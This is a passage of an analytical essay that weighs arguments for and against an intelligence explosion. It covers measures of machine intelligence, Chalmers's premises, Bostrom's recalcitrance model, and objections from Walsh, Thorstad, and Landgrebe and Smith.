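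Many researchers accept g, but others think it is a product of the statistics. In an essay that Qualia Computing (2016) reposted, David Pearce called g a "statistical artefact" of culture-bound IQ tests. On the Singularity, he thought that exponential growth in computing power might bring exponential growth in intelligence if general intelligence were a single quantity in the brain, but that many facets of intelligence don't improve just because a processor gets faster.

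Even if g is real in people, it may not apply to machines. Among people, long arms usually go with long legs, so one number for body size predicts both quite well. The same number would be useless for comparing snakes with ostriches. Chalmers acknowledged that correlations between human abilities need not hold in other systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that this doesn't establish human-level intelligence. The link between success at such puzzles and wider abilities may hold only in people.

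An IQ score also gives a person's rank within the human population, not an amount of intelligence. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. On the usual bell curve, about one person in 77 billion would score 200 or higher, and only about 8 billion people are alive. An "IQ of 400" would not mean that a machine had four times as much intelligence as the average person.

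Machines may have their own common factor. The research institute Epoch AI rates AI models on a single capability scale. GPT-4 scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162, with a margin of about three points either way for the newer model. So one number can usefully rank AI models. But the scale doesn't automatically apply to people, because abilities that improve together in models may not go together in people.

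### Measures for any system

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning humans. In their 2007 definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, and

- π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program;
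- V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in environment μ;
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ on a chosen reference machine;
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that μ receives.

The formula gives more weight to simpler environments. An environment that needs a program ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to the formula because it doesn't weight all problems equally.

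The weakness is that the definition doesn't specify which reference machine, or programming language, to use, and a program that is short in one language can be long in another. Suppose Ann gets full reward in a maze and nothing in a card game, and Bob does the reverse. On one reference machine, the maze takes 10 bits to describe and the card game takes 20. Counting only these two environments, Ann scores 2^(−10) and Bob scores 2^(−20), so Ann is rated about a thousand times as intelligent as Bob. On another machine the lengths could be reversed, and Bob would be rated about a thousand times as intelligent as Ann, though neither of them had changed. Somebody has to choose the machine, and a choice that seems natural to us may bring back the human bias that the formula otherwise avoids.

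Universal intelligence also can't be used directly as a measure, because no program can compute K for every environment. Goldfeder and colleagues add that no finite system could perform strongly in all computable environments. This counts against universal intelligence as a goal for engineers, but it matters less for a measure, since an exam can rank students even if nobody could get full marks.

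In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. This is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew to begin with, how much experience it had, and how different the tasks were from that experience. Suppose two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, one after 500 games and the other after 50 million. A test of skill would give them the same score, but by Chollet's definition the first is much more intelligent.

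Chollet's measure fixes a problem with testing skill, which is that a developer can produce skill with enough practice data. But it doesn't give a single scale for all minds, because someone still has to choose the scope of tasks, and a scope made up of human tasks will favour humans. Chollet admitted that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but it seems harmless, since "general" can mean broad without meaning unlimited.

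### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took the opposite approach and used a human standard, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, leaving out physical skills such as movement and touch, and weighted each at 10%. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. They test the abilities with tasks that a person can grade by hand, such as recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday.

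| Ability (out of 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

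These scores describe the models of 2023 and 2025 and don't show how the models of late 2026 would do. Later papers, including *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, continue to use them.

The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system that scored 90% overall but couldn't store memories would have a kind of amnesia. They also describe how developers hide such gaps, for example by feeding a whole set of documents back into the model's working memory every time. This looks like remembering, but it uses a lot of computation and fails when a task takes weeks.

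*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. The total also depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 scores 97% if we count only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 28% if we count only speed and the three kinds of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one reasonable choice among many. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this problem can't be solved, because for any formula that combines abilities into one number, someone can write another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

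The score can be used to tell whether a machine has equalled us, but not how far it has surpassed us, which also limits its use for anyone interested in the Singularity. Each ability contributes at most 10%, so a machine that is slightly better than an educated adult at mathematics gets the same mark as one that is a thousand times better.

### Scores that explode on one scale only

Suppose we did agree on a test with no upper limit, and that four generations of machines scored 100, 200, 400 and 800. This looks like an explosion, but we could also report the logarithm of each score, or divide each score by itself plus 100:

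| Generation | Score | Logarithm of score | Score ÷ (score + 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200 | 2.30 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 400 | 2.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.90 | 0.89 |

On the first scale, each gain is twice as big as the last. On the second, the gains are equal. On the third, the gains shrink, and no machine can ever reach 1. Every column has the same machines in the same order. Any rescaling that keeps this order leaves the claim that a machine surpasses a person unchanged, but it can change whether intelligence is exploding.

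Chalmers acknowledged that if the argument for an explosion works on one measure, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore allowed only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive judgements of intelligence, so that the conclusion still means that machines will be far more intelligent than people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any measure people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on it would still matter enormously.

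Intuition only partly settles which scale to use. It rules out scales on which Einstein is barely ahead of a mouse, but most people have no intuition about whether to use a score or its logarithm. That choice affects even the definition of superintelligence. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the cleverest human scores 100. On the plain scale, a machine as far beyond the human as the human is beyond the mouse needs a score of 199. On the logarithmic scale, the mouse is at 0 and the human is at 2, so the machine has to reach 4, which is a score of 10,000 on the plain scale.

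Chalmers also suggested defining each step as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. The steps then add up to superintelligence, but these definitions assume that intelligence has a scale with a true zero, which the critic doubts.

A better answer is to describe the machines in units such as hours or money, which don't measure intelligence. Chalmers came close to this when he imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years (about 158 million seconds) on the Manhattan Project. People could disagree about whether such a being is twice or a million times as intelligent as we are, but rescaling intelligence wouldn't change how long the work took. He also restated his argument in terms of narrower capacities, such as programming ability, without using the concept of intelligence.

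### A machine that is both better and worse

The measures disagree most about uneven systems, and AI systems so far have been very uneven. Suppose people score 100 on each of ten abilities, and a machine scores 1,000 on five of them and 10 on the other five. Here are three reasonable ways to get one number for the machine:

- The ordinary average is 505, so the machine is about five times as intelligent as a person.
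- The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is exactly 100, so the machine equals a person.
- The lowest score is 10, so the machine is a tenth as intelligent as a person.

If human-level AI has to be at least as capable as a person across the range of intellectual tasks, this machine doesn't qualify, because it fails at half of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes the same about the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, since their definition requires parity across the whole profile. But saying only that the machine falls short of human intelligence leaves out that it is ten times better than us at the other half of the tasks.

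We have the same difficulty with animals. The New Atlantis, discussing the technology writer Kevin Kelly's attack on the "mythical ladder" of intelligence, notes that dogs understand human gestures in ways that chimpanzees can't, while crows use tools in ways that dogs can't. Asking which is the most intelligent isn't very meaningful.

Some comparisons avoid this problem. If one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it ranks higher however we weight the abilities. We can therefore say a person is more intelligent than a mouse at the kinds of problem people care about, with little concern for the exact weights. The ranking depends on the weights when each system is better than the other at something.

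Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's abilities to remain uneven. They call AI "strange intelligence", which can be superhuman at some tasks and worse than a child at others. They argue that one ridiculous mistake doesn't show that such a system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that we lack it. They doubt that AI will ever pass through a stage of being humanlike overall. Some gaps close quickly, though. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1% on a set of unfamiliar environments, and by September 2026 a newer model had scored over 60%.

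Boden's "equal" therefore has at least two readings. If it means equal on some average of abilities, the date depends on how the abilities are weighted, and a machine could be equal while still unable to remember what happened the day before. If it means equal at everything, the date depends on the last ability to reach human level. By then the machine would probably have been better than humans at most of the others for years.

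## Whether a machine that equals human intelligence would surpass it

Boden conceded that AI could probably surpass us if it could equal us. Chalmers gave two arguments for his equivalence premise, that a machine will one day equal us.

### Copying the brain and repeating evolution

The emulation argument holds that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that the emulation would count as AI. Chalmers supported the first step by pointing out that every other organ appears to be a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws. The second step assumes that a computer can simulate small-scale physical processes as closely as anyone likes. In his reply to critics, Chalmers guessed that people would simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for anything else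 that matters inside the brain and a third century for the body and its surroundings, but admitted that these estimates weren't science.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing around 2017, was more pessimistic. Biologists had spent thirty years studying a worm with 302 neurons, and a project to simulate it from the bottom up was not yet halfway done. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons. Brooks suggested that people would not be able to move into a brain simulation for another couple of centuries. That is within the time Chalmers allowed, so it does not rebut him.

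The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But that result may have been extraordinarily lucky. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, that planet's inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, so our own existence is weak evidence that the process is easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who raised this problem, thought octopuses were better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours and we would be here to ask the question with or without them. Chalmers took the worry seriously enough to rely mainly on emulation.

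### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that any of this can work. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human-level AI requires technology at least about as intelligent as we are.
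2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So human-level AI is impossible.

They infer that the Singularity is impossible too. They think an AI that tried to build a more intelligent successor would need people's help at first, and that only a human-level AI could persuade people to take on such a complicated project.

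A complex system, in the technical sense used here, changes its own parts and interactions over time, its behaviour depends on a long history, and averaging over it loses information. Simon (2023), reviewing the book, considers a list of seven such features essential to the argument. Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming the obstacles would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and "We are not holding our breath." In the second edition (2025), Landgrebe and Smith keep the core argument and apply it to large language models such as ChatGPT.

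Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, answered the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He mainly objects to the word "cannot" in the fourth step, which could mean that nobody currently knows a way to model complex systems, or that no way could exist. The conclusion requires the second meaning, but he finds evidence only for the first. Mathematicians can prove that no program correctly decides, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. At a crucial point they appeal instead to the opinions of the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg. Rapaport notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, yet people later invented it.

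Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs such a good model. People misunderstand puns and crash cars, so a machine could make mistakes and still match them. A balloonist can fly without tracking every atom of gas in the balloon. Many AI researchers want a machine that produces intelligent behaviour by any means, rather than a copy of the brain, so the second step is also doubtful. He compares the argument to saying that people can only reach the moon by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

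Landgrebe and Smith reply that the errors in imperfect models grow exponentially. This happens in weather forecasting, which is why nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon three months from now. But a weather simulation that runs for three months still produces realistic weather. Likewise, an emulation of Alice might soon start saying different things from Alice and still talk as sensibly as she does. A slightly wrong brain simulation might instead drift into nonsense, and nobody has run one to find out. This makes the emulation argument uncertain, which is a much weaker conclusion than the one Landgrebe and Smith draw.

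### Older objections, and Boden's

The older objections in principle come from four philosophers and physicists:

- Lucas started from Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable. He thought a person could see that the sentence was true, and so couldn't be a machine following those rules. But she can only see this if she knows that the rules are consistent, which she may not know about rules as complicated as her own mind.
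- Penrose thought that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers thought that engineers could use such processes too, and that an ordinary computer might even direct the work.
- Dreyfus argued that human thought doesn't consist of applying explicit rules to symbols. Chalmers replied that it may still be mechanical, for instance in the way that a network of simple connected units is. Today's neural networks are of this broad kind.
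- Searle argued that a man who knew no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and would still understand nothing. This doesn't affect Chalmers's argument, because he measured intelligence by behaviour.

Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection was that something non-physical affects the brain and that nobody can reproduce it. He saw little evidence for this, but he didn't consider the matter entirely settled.

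Landgrebe and Smith agree with Boden that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and their requirement for a model that predicts the brain is about as demanding as her requirement for a complete theory of human psychology. But Boden concluded only that the project was probably too difficult in practice, not that it was impossible.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued, much as Boden did, that designing a machine more intelligent than people requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that people could build an emulation first and then develop the theory by experimenting on it. He added that machine learning might reach human-level AI by a route quite unlike human thought, which is also a good answer to Boden.

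### Methods that people can extend

Suppose somebody does build a machine as intelligent as an average person. Chalmers's argument that machines will soon pass the cleverest person relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems:

1. If there is human-level AI, people will have made it by an extendible method.
2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
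3. Extending it will produce AI more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers thought that the second and third steps followed from the definition, which leaves only the first to defend. The third step doesn't quite follow. An easy improvement might take a machine from average to slightly above average, after which improvements might get hard. For the third step to hold, the method has to remain extendible across the whole range of human ability. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, Chalmers replied that a small, finite amount of extendibility was enough. The amount needed depends on how wide the range of human ability is.

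Some methods aren't extendible. Having children reliably creates human intelligence, but Chalmers pointed out that better sex wouldn't make the babies geniuses. Similarly, once a brain emulation of Alice is accurate, improving its accuracy would make it more like Alice but no more intelligent than she is.

Chalmers's main argument that machines will equal us is about brain emulation, which on its own doesn't lead to machines that surpass us. He suggested that researchers could get further by modifying emulated brains, or by learning enough from experiments on them to find a better method. He also thought that if human-level AI is possible at all, it should be possible through learning or artificial evolution.

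Machine learning looks much more extendible. Developers train a system by running a learning algorithm on data, and they can improve the algorithm, collect more data, use a larger network or train for longer. Any one of these could stop helping, but developers could then try the others, and it would be surprising if they all stopped helping just as the machine reached human intelligence.

### Speed, copies and scale

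A machine could also outperform people without a better design. A digital engineer who thought 100 times as fast as a human one would do a century of thinking in a year. Each human engineer takes more than twenty years to train, but a trained program can be copied as quickly as any other file of its size. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, adds that a program doesn't sleep and can run on more memory and processors, and that programmers can edit its code far more quickly than anyone can edit DNA.

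Running many copies of a program helps a lot with some problems and not at all with others. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of solving a problem, the attempts are independent, and anybody can recognise a correct solution. With fifty copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Adding copies doesn't help if each has no chance of solving the problem. Copies of one program also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would usually be smaller than in this example.

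Chalmers didn't count speed alone as intelligence, so on his definition a fast copy of an average person still has average intelligence. The distinction might not matter to a company that employed a million such copies. Making a neural network larger is different from running it faster, because a larger network can learn things that a smaller one can't.

### Whether people are near a limit

Machines might still stall close to our level. Chalmers considered three possible reasons:

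- Humans may be about as intelligent as anything can be.
- Humans may be at a local maximum, where no small change makes a system like us more intelligent.
- Our ability to create intelligence may happen to run out at our own level.

It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were the highest level possible. Evolution produced humans recently, and it had to work with a brain that runs on about 20 watts and fits through a birth canal, constraints that engineers don't face.

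Improving a mind only by small steps can leave it stuck at a local maximum, just as a hiker in fog who only walks uphill will stop at the top of a small hill even if there is a mountain nearby. Chalmers thought this less likely because minds can vary in so many ways. Suppose that for each feature of a mind there is a 50% chance that no small change to it helps. With two independent features, the chance of being stuck is one in four. With a hundred, it is about one in 10³⁰. The true chance is much higher, because real features aren't independent and evolution has already made many of the easy improvements. But designers can also make large changes, just as people invented the aeroplane without gradually modifying a bird.

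The third possibility also looks like a coincidence, unless something about how people build AI, possibly its training data, ties it to the human level.

### Systems trained on human work

A language model first learns by predicting text, most of which people wrote. A program that perfectly predicted a mediocre chess player's moves would play mediocre chess, so one might expect a model trained on human work to stop improving near the level of the best of that work.

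Imitation can take a machine past individual people, though. One model can learn from doctors, lawyers and plumbers, and no person has time to learn all three jobs. The model can also average out the mistakes of the people it imitates. If three doctors each diagnose correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But voting won't identify a disease that none of the doctors has heard of.

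Learning by trial and reward can avoid the limit set by human data, and the clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that was given only the rules, started with random moves and learned by playing millions of games against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught program was the stronger player within a day, so in Go the human data did hold the program back.

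The evidence from language models is less clear. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct answers to problems in subjects like mathematics and programming, without showing it human solutions at that stage. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. But later in 2025 Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training, and found that the original models solved at least as many problems when given enough attempts. The training seemed mostly to make the models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. That can't explain AlphaGo Zero's improvement, because it started with random moves.

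Trial and reward also requires a quick and reliable way to score each attempt. The rules of Go determine who won, and a computer can check a sum or run a program, but there is no comparable way to score marriage advice. Landgrebe and Smith similarly argue that AlphaGo's method works only in closed settings with fixed rules. It does work best there, but much of mathematics and programming can also be checked automatically. The human-data ceiling is therefore a greater obstacle in subjects where attempts are hard to score.

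### Walsh's six arguments

The AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would grow exponentially. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) defines the Singularity as the point where a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, and gives six arguments that this growth might not happen. Yampolskiy had published very similar arguments a year earlier, but in his reply to Walsh he reconsidered all six and leaned towards thinking a Singularity likely.

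Walsh's best-known argument is that a dog probably still wouldn't play chess however much its brain were sped up. Yampolskiy replied that most IQ tests are timed, so a faster thinker would score higher, and that a dog might learn to play a decent game with thousands of years of training. The second reply is pure speculation, as he partly admitted by saying that nobody can settle the matter without simulating a dog. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the better answer that brain emulation undermines the analogy. The extension premise is about what happens after someone builds a human-level machine, and a sped-up human already knows how to play chess. Walsh is right that speed doesn't supply a missing ability, but he needs to say which ability a human-level machine would lack.

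Walsh also argued that human intelligence is just one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to us, so there is no reason to expect a tipping point there. Yampolskiy replied that humans are special because, given unlimited time and memory, a person could compute anything that a computer could. But a laptop with unlimited time and memory could do the same, and laptops haven't set off an intelligence explosion. Walsh's argument is the better one, though it also makes it more likely that machines would surpass us, because if our level is nothing special, there is no particular reason for their progress to stop there.

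Walsh's third argument, which he considered one of the strongest, was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how you learn it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but the learning algorithms hadn't improved themselves. People also find it easier to get better at French than to get better at learning in general. Walsh therefore objected to Chalmers's claim that people would soon improve whatever learning algorithm had produced human-level AI.

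Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence would be better than us at everything, including AI research. This assumes that somebody has already built one, and he conceded that Walsh's objection was probably the strongest of the six. But the extension premise doesn't require machines to improve themselves, because people can improve them. Walsh himself credited the progress in deep learning largely to larger data sets and deeper networks. In that case, people extended a method without finding a fundamentally better algorithm. Walsh's argument weakens the case for an intelligence explosion more than the case that machines will surpass us.

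The fourth argument, that improvements get smaller and smaller, is also mainly about the explosion. The fifth is that intelligence may have limits. These could be physical, such as the speed of light, or could emerge in complex systems. For example, the number of stable relationships a person can maintain seems to be limited to between 100 and 250. Walsh admitted that there was no reason to think humans were at such a limit, but he saw little reason to think it was far above us either. Yampolskiy thought the limits might be too far away to matter. He also noted that some tasks have a maximum possible level of performance. Researchers announced in 2007 that they had solved draughts, which means that no machine, however intelligent, can play it better than the solution.

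Walsh's last argument concerns problems that get harder very quickly as they get bigger. Suppose a puzzle with n pieces takes 2ⁿ steps. A machine a million times faster can manage only about 20 more pieces in the same time. And no amount of intelligence will solve a problem that mathematicians have proved unsolvable. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve such problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. People face the same constraints, so the argument limits how far ahead of us a machine could get on certain problems but gives no reason to think it wouldn't get ahead.

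### How long chess and Go took

Chalmers's third step depends on how long it takes to cross the range of human ability, and games are one of the few areas where people have measured this. In 1983 the chess computer Belle became the first to earn a master's rating in the United States, the level of a very strong amateur. It took another 14 years for a computer to beat the world champion, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in May 1997.

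Progress was faster in Go. In 2012 the program Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya, but only with a four-stone head start. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol on equal terms in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero then went from playing random moves to playing well beyond Lee's level in three days, although DeepMind's researchers had spent years working out how to build it.

Machines did not stop at the human level in either game. This counts against the idea that the best human players are close to a natural limit, and suggests that the human range can be fairly narrow compared with what machines can reach. The two games also show that "soon after" could mean a few years or more than a decade, even when researchers have a clear target.

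The results in chess and Go show much less about general ability. Both games have fixed rules, full information and a clear winner, and people cite them partly because machines won. Deep Blue couldn't hold a conversation about chess, and AlphaGo couldn't have designed AlphaGo Zero. A machine with general human-level ability might pass us in some subjects within days and remain behind in others for decades, depending on how easily people can create practice tasks and score the results.

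### Passing us by a little or by a lot

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, and Kasparov won the first game. AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0. Both programs surpassed the best human play, but predicting Deep Blue's narrow win would not have justified confidence in a win as lopsided as AlphaGo Zero's.

The same is true of intelligence in general. The case for the extension premise is good because it requires only a narrow margin, which any one of several ordinary improvements could provide. Walsh accepts that machines will surpass us, but he thinks we may have to program much of the improvement "painfully ourselves".

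Superintelligence requires a much wider margin over human intelligence, and an intelligence explosion also requires machines to design better machines. AlphaGo Zero got better at Go by playing itself, but people had written its learning algorithm, which did not change during training.

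## Whether machines smarter than people would set off an explosion

Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could out-design people. Chalmers's amplification premise makes nearly the same claim: if there is AI more intelligent than any human, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters. His argument for it is a mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes. Chalmers called the first machine more intelligent than any human AI₁, and its creator, whether a person or a machine, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. The argument then runs:

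1. AI₁ exceeds its creator by δ.
2. Any machine that exceeds its creator by at least δ can create a machine that exceeds it by at least δ in turn.
3. Machines use this ability unless a defeater stops them, so AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on.
4. Enough steps of at least δ add up to superintelligence.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the second step. Chalmers based that step on the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

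In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers recalled a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in a Berkeley audience. The teacher defined a "superteacher" as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Chalmers answered that we may not be able to train a superteacher in the first place, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, especially as they approach the limits of the human brain. So Good's reasoning isn't enough by itself, and a defender has to show that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects.

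### Ten per cent a generation

Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, on a scale where such percentages make sense. The 49th generation would be the first to exceed a hundred times the starting level, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. At one generation a year, that would take about half a century.

Now suppose the gains shrink. Chalmers himself described a case where a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is

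1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The machines never get more than about 21% above where they started, however many generations they build. Even with a much milder slowdown, where each gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), they level off at about 2.7 times the starting level.

McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each gain has to be at least δ. That is true, but McDermott can still reject the second step of the argument by denying that the next machine in the series will exist. Chalmers accepted that the dispute depends on this. He called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

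He needed the thesis to hold for only one type of AI system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. His fallback was that if better designs ran out early, faster hardware and more copies might still produce something as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. But that relies on a supply of fast hardware, and it gives up the claim that better designers keep producing better designers.

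### Turing and the average person

Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is a comparison between Turing and an average human. He considered the difference in their design abilities relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. So a 10% increase in intelligence might well produce a gain of more than 10% in the next generation.

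Thorstad had two main objections. The first was that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still to be made, and large gains at one favourable moment don't show that such gains will continue through many rounds of improvement. The second was that Chalmers conflated intelligence with design ability. Thorstad thought many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

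Chalmers can avoid the second problem by talking only about design ability, as Thorstad acknowledged. But then the example has to show that a better designer creates a better *designer*, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. It also isn't obvious that the gap between Turing and the average person was small, since his inventions might be evidence that it was very large. The example therefore gives the thesis almost no support.

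Yudkowsky offered different evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In a summary of that work, he suggested treating the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that the benefit of extra brain tissue was increasing, presumably because evolution was wiring brains better. The reasoning is that large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, so natural selection would have stopped enlarging them if each addition had helped much less than the one before.

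This evidence is better than the Turing example because it covers a long stretch of improvement rather than one moment. It still doesn't test the feedback in an intelligence explosion, because larger brains didn't make natural selection any better at producing brains. The evidence also concerns survival and reproduction, which a brain could keep improving without getting proportionately better at designing minds.

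### Bostrom's eighteen months

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced the row of dominoes with an equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. At first, people supply the effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a later "crossover", when much of the effort comes from the AI itself. After that, a more intelligent machine improves itself faster.

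Bostrom's best-known version of the model reaches infinity in 18 months. Call the machine's intelligence I, and let people supply a constant effort c. He supposed that, with people alone doing the work, the machine's capacity doubles every 18 months. For constant effort to produce steady doubling, recalcitrance has to fall as 1/I. Once the machine adds its own effort, also equal to I, the equation becomes

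dI/dt = (c + I) ÷ (1/I) = (c + I) × I

Start the clock when the machine contributes as much as the people do, so that I = c. If x is the machine's intelligence as a multiple of its starting level and t is the time in months, the solution is

x/(1 + x) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

This gives a doubling after 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase after 17.97 months and infinity at 18 months. Thorstad reports the same results from the book, apart from rounding.

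The outcome depends almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance. Once the machine does nearly all the work, the possibilities include:

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date |
| Stays the same | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | Linear |

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that a system's intelligence would be easy to improve. After the first brain emulation, programmers might quickly simplify it. A system could read the whole Library of Congress, or run on more hardware. Thorstad accepted that such improvements were plausible, but saw no reason to think they would be large and sustained enough to lead to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a threshold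 of general reasoning ability and then improve itself rapidly. Thorstad replied that Bostrom was only restating the hope of an explosion, without giving evidence for it.

In support of the 1/I assumption, Bostrom pointed out that doubling every 18 months would roughly match Moore's law combined with advances in software. Thorstad objected that computers didn't become twice as intelligent each time their chips doubled in capacity, and that the research effort was far from constant. Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry needed about eighteen times as much research to keep up the same pace.

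Thorstad is right about both facts, but he goes too far in concluding that hardware's recalcitrance increased. Recalcitrance is the effort per *unit* of improvement. Over those 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, and so did the number that engineers added each year. If effort rose only eighteen-fold, the effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Only the effort per *doubling* increased. So Bostrom's assumption was too optimistic for chips, though not by much. The larger problem for Bostrom is that a chip's transistor count is a poor measure of its intelligence, and nobody has shown that intelligence grew in the same way.

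### Thorstad's case for slower growth

Thorstad gives five general reasons for scepticism: the burden of proof, the weak link between computing power and intelligence, physical limits, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and bottlenecks.

He thinks that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth, up to the point where machines exceed us as we exceed mice, is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and that defenders must do more than show it is possible. This objection is fair and counts heavily against confident predictions of infinity in 18 months. It counts less against the claim that feedback might be strong enough to speed up progress for a while, since that depends on quantities that researchers can try to measure.

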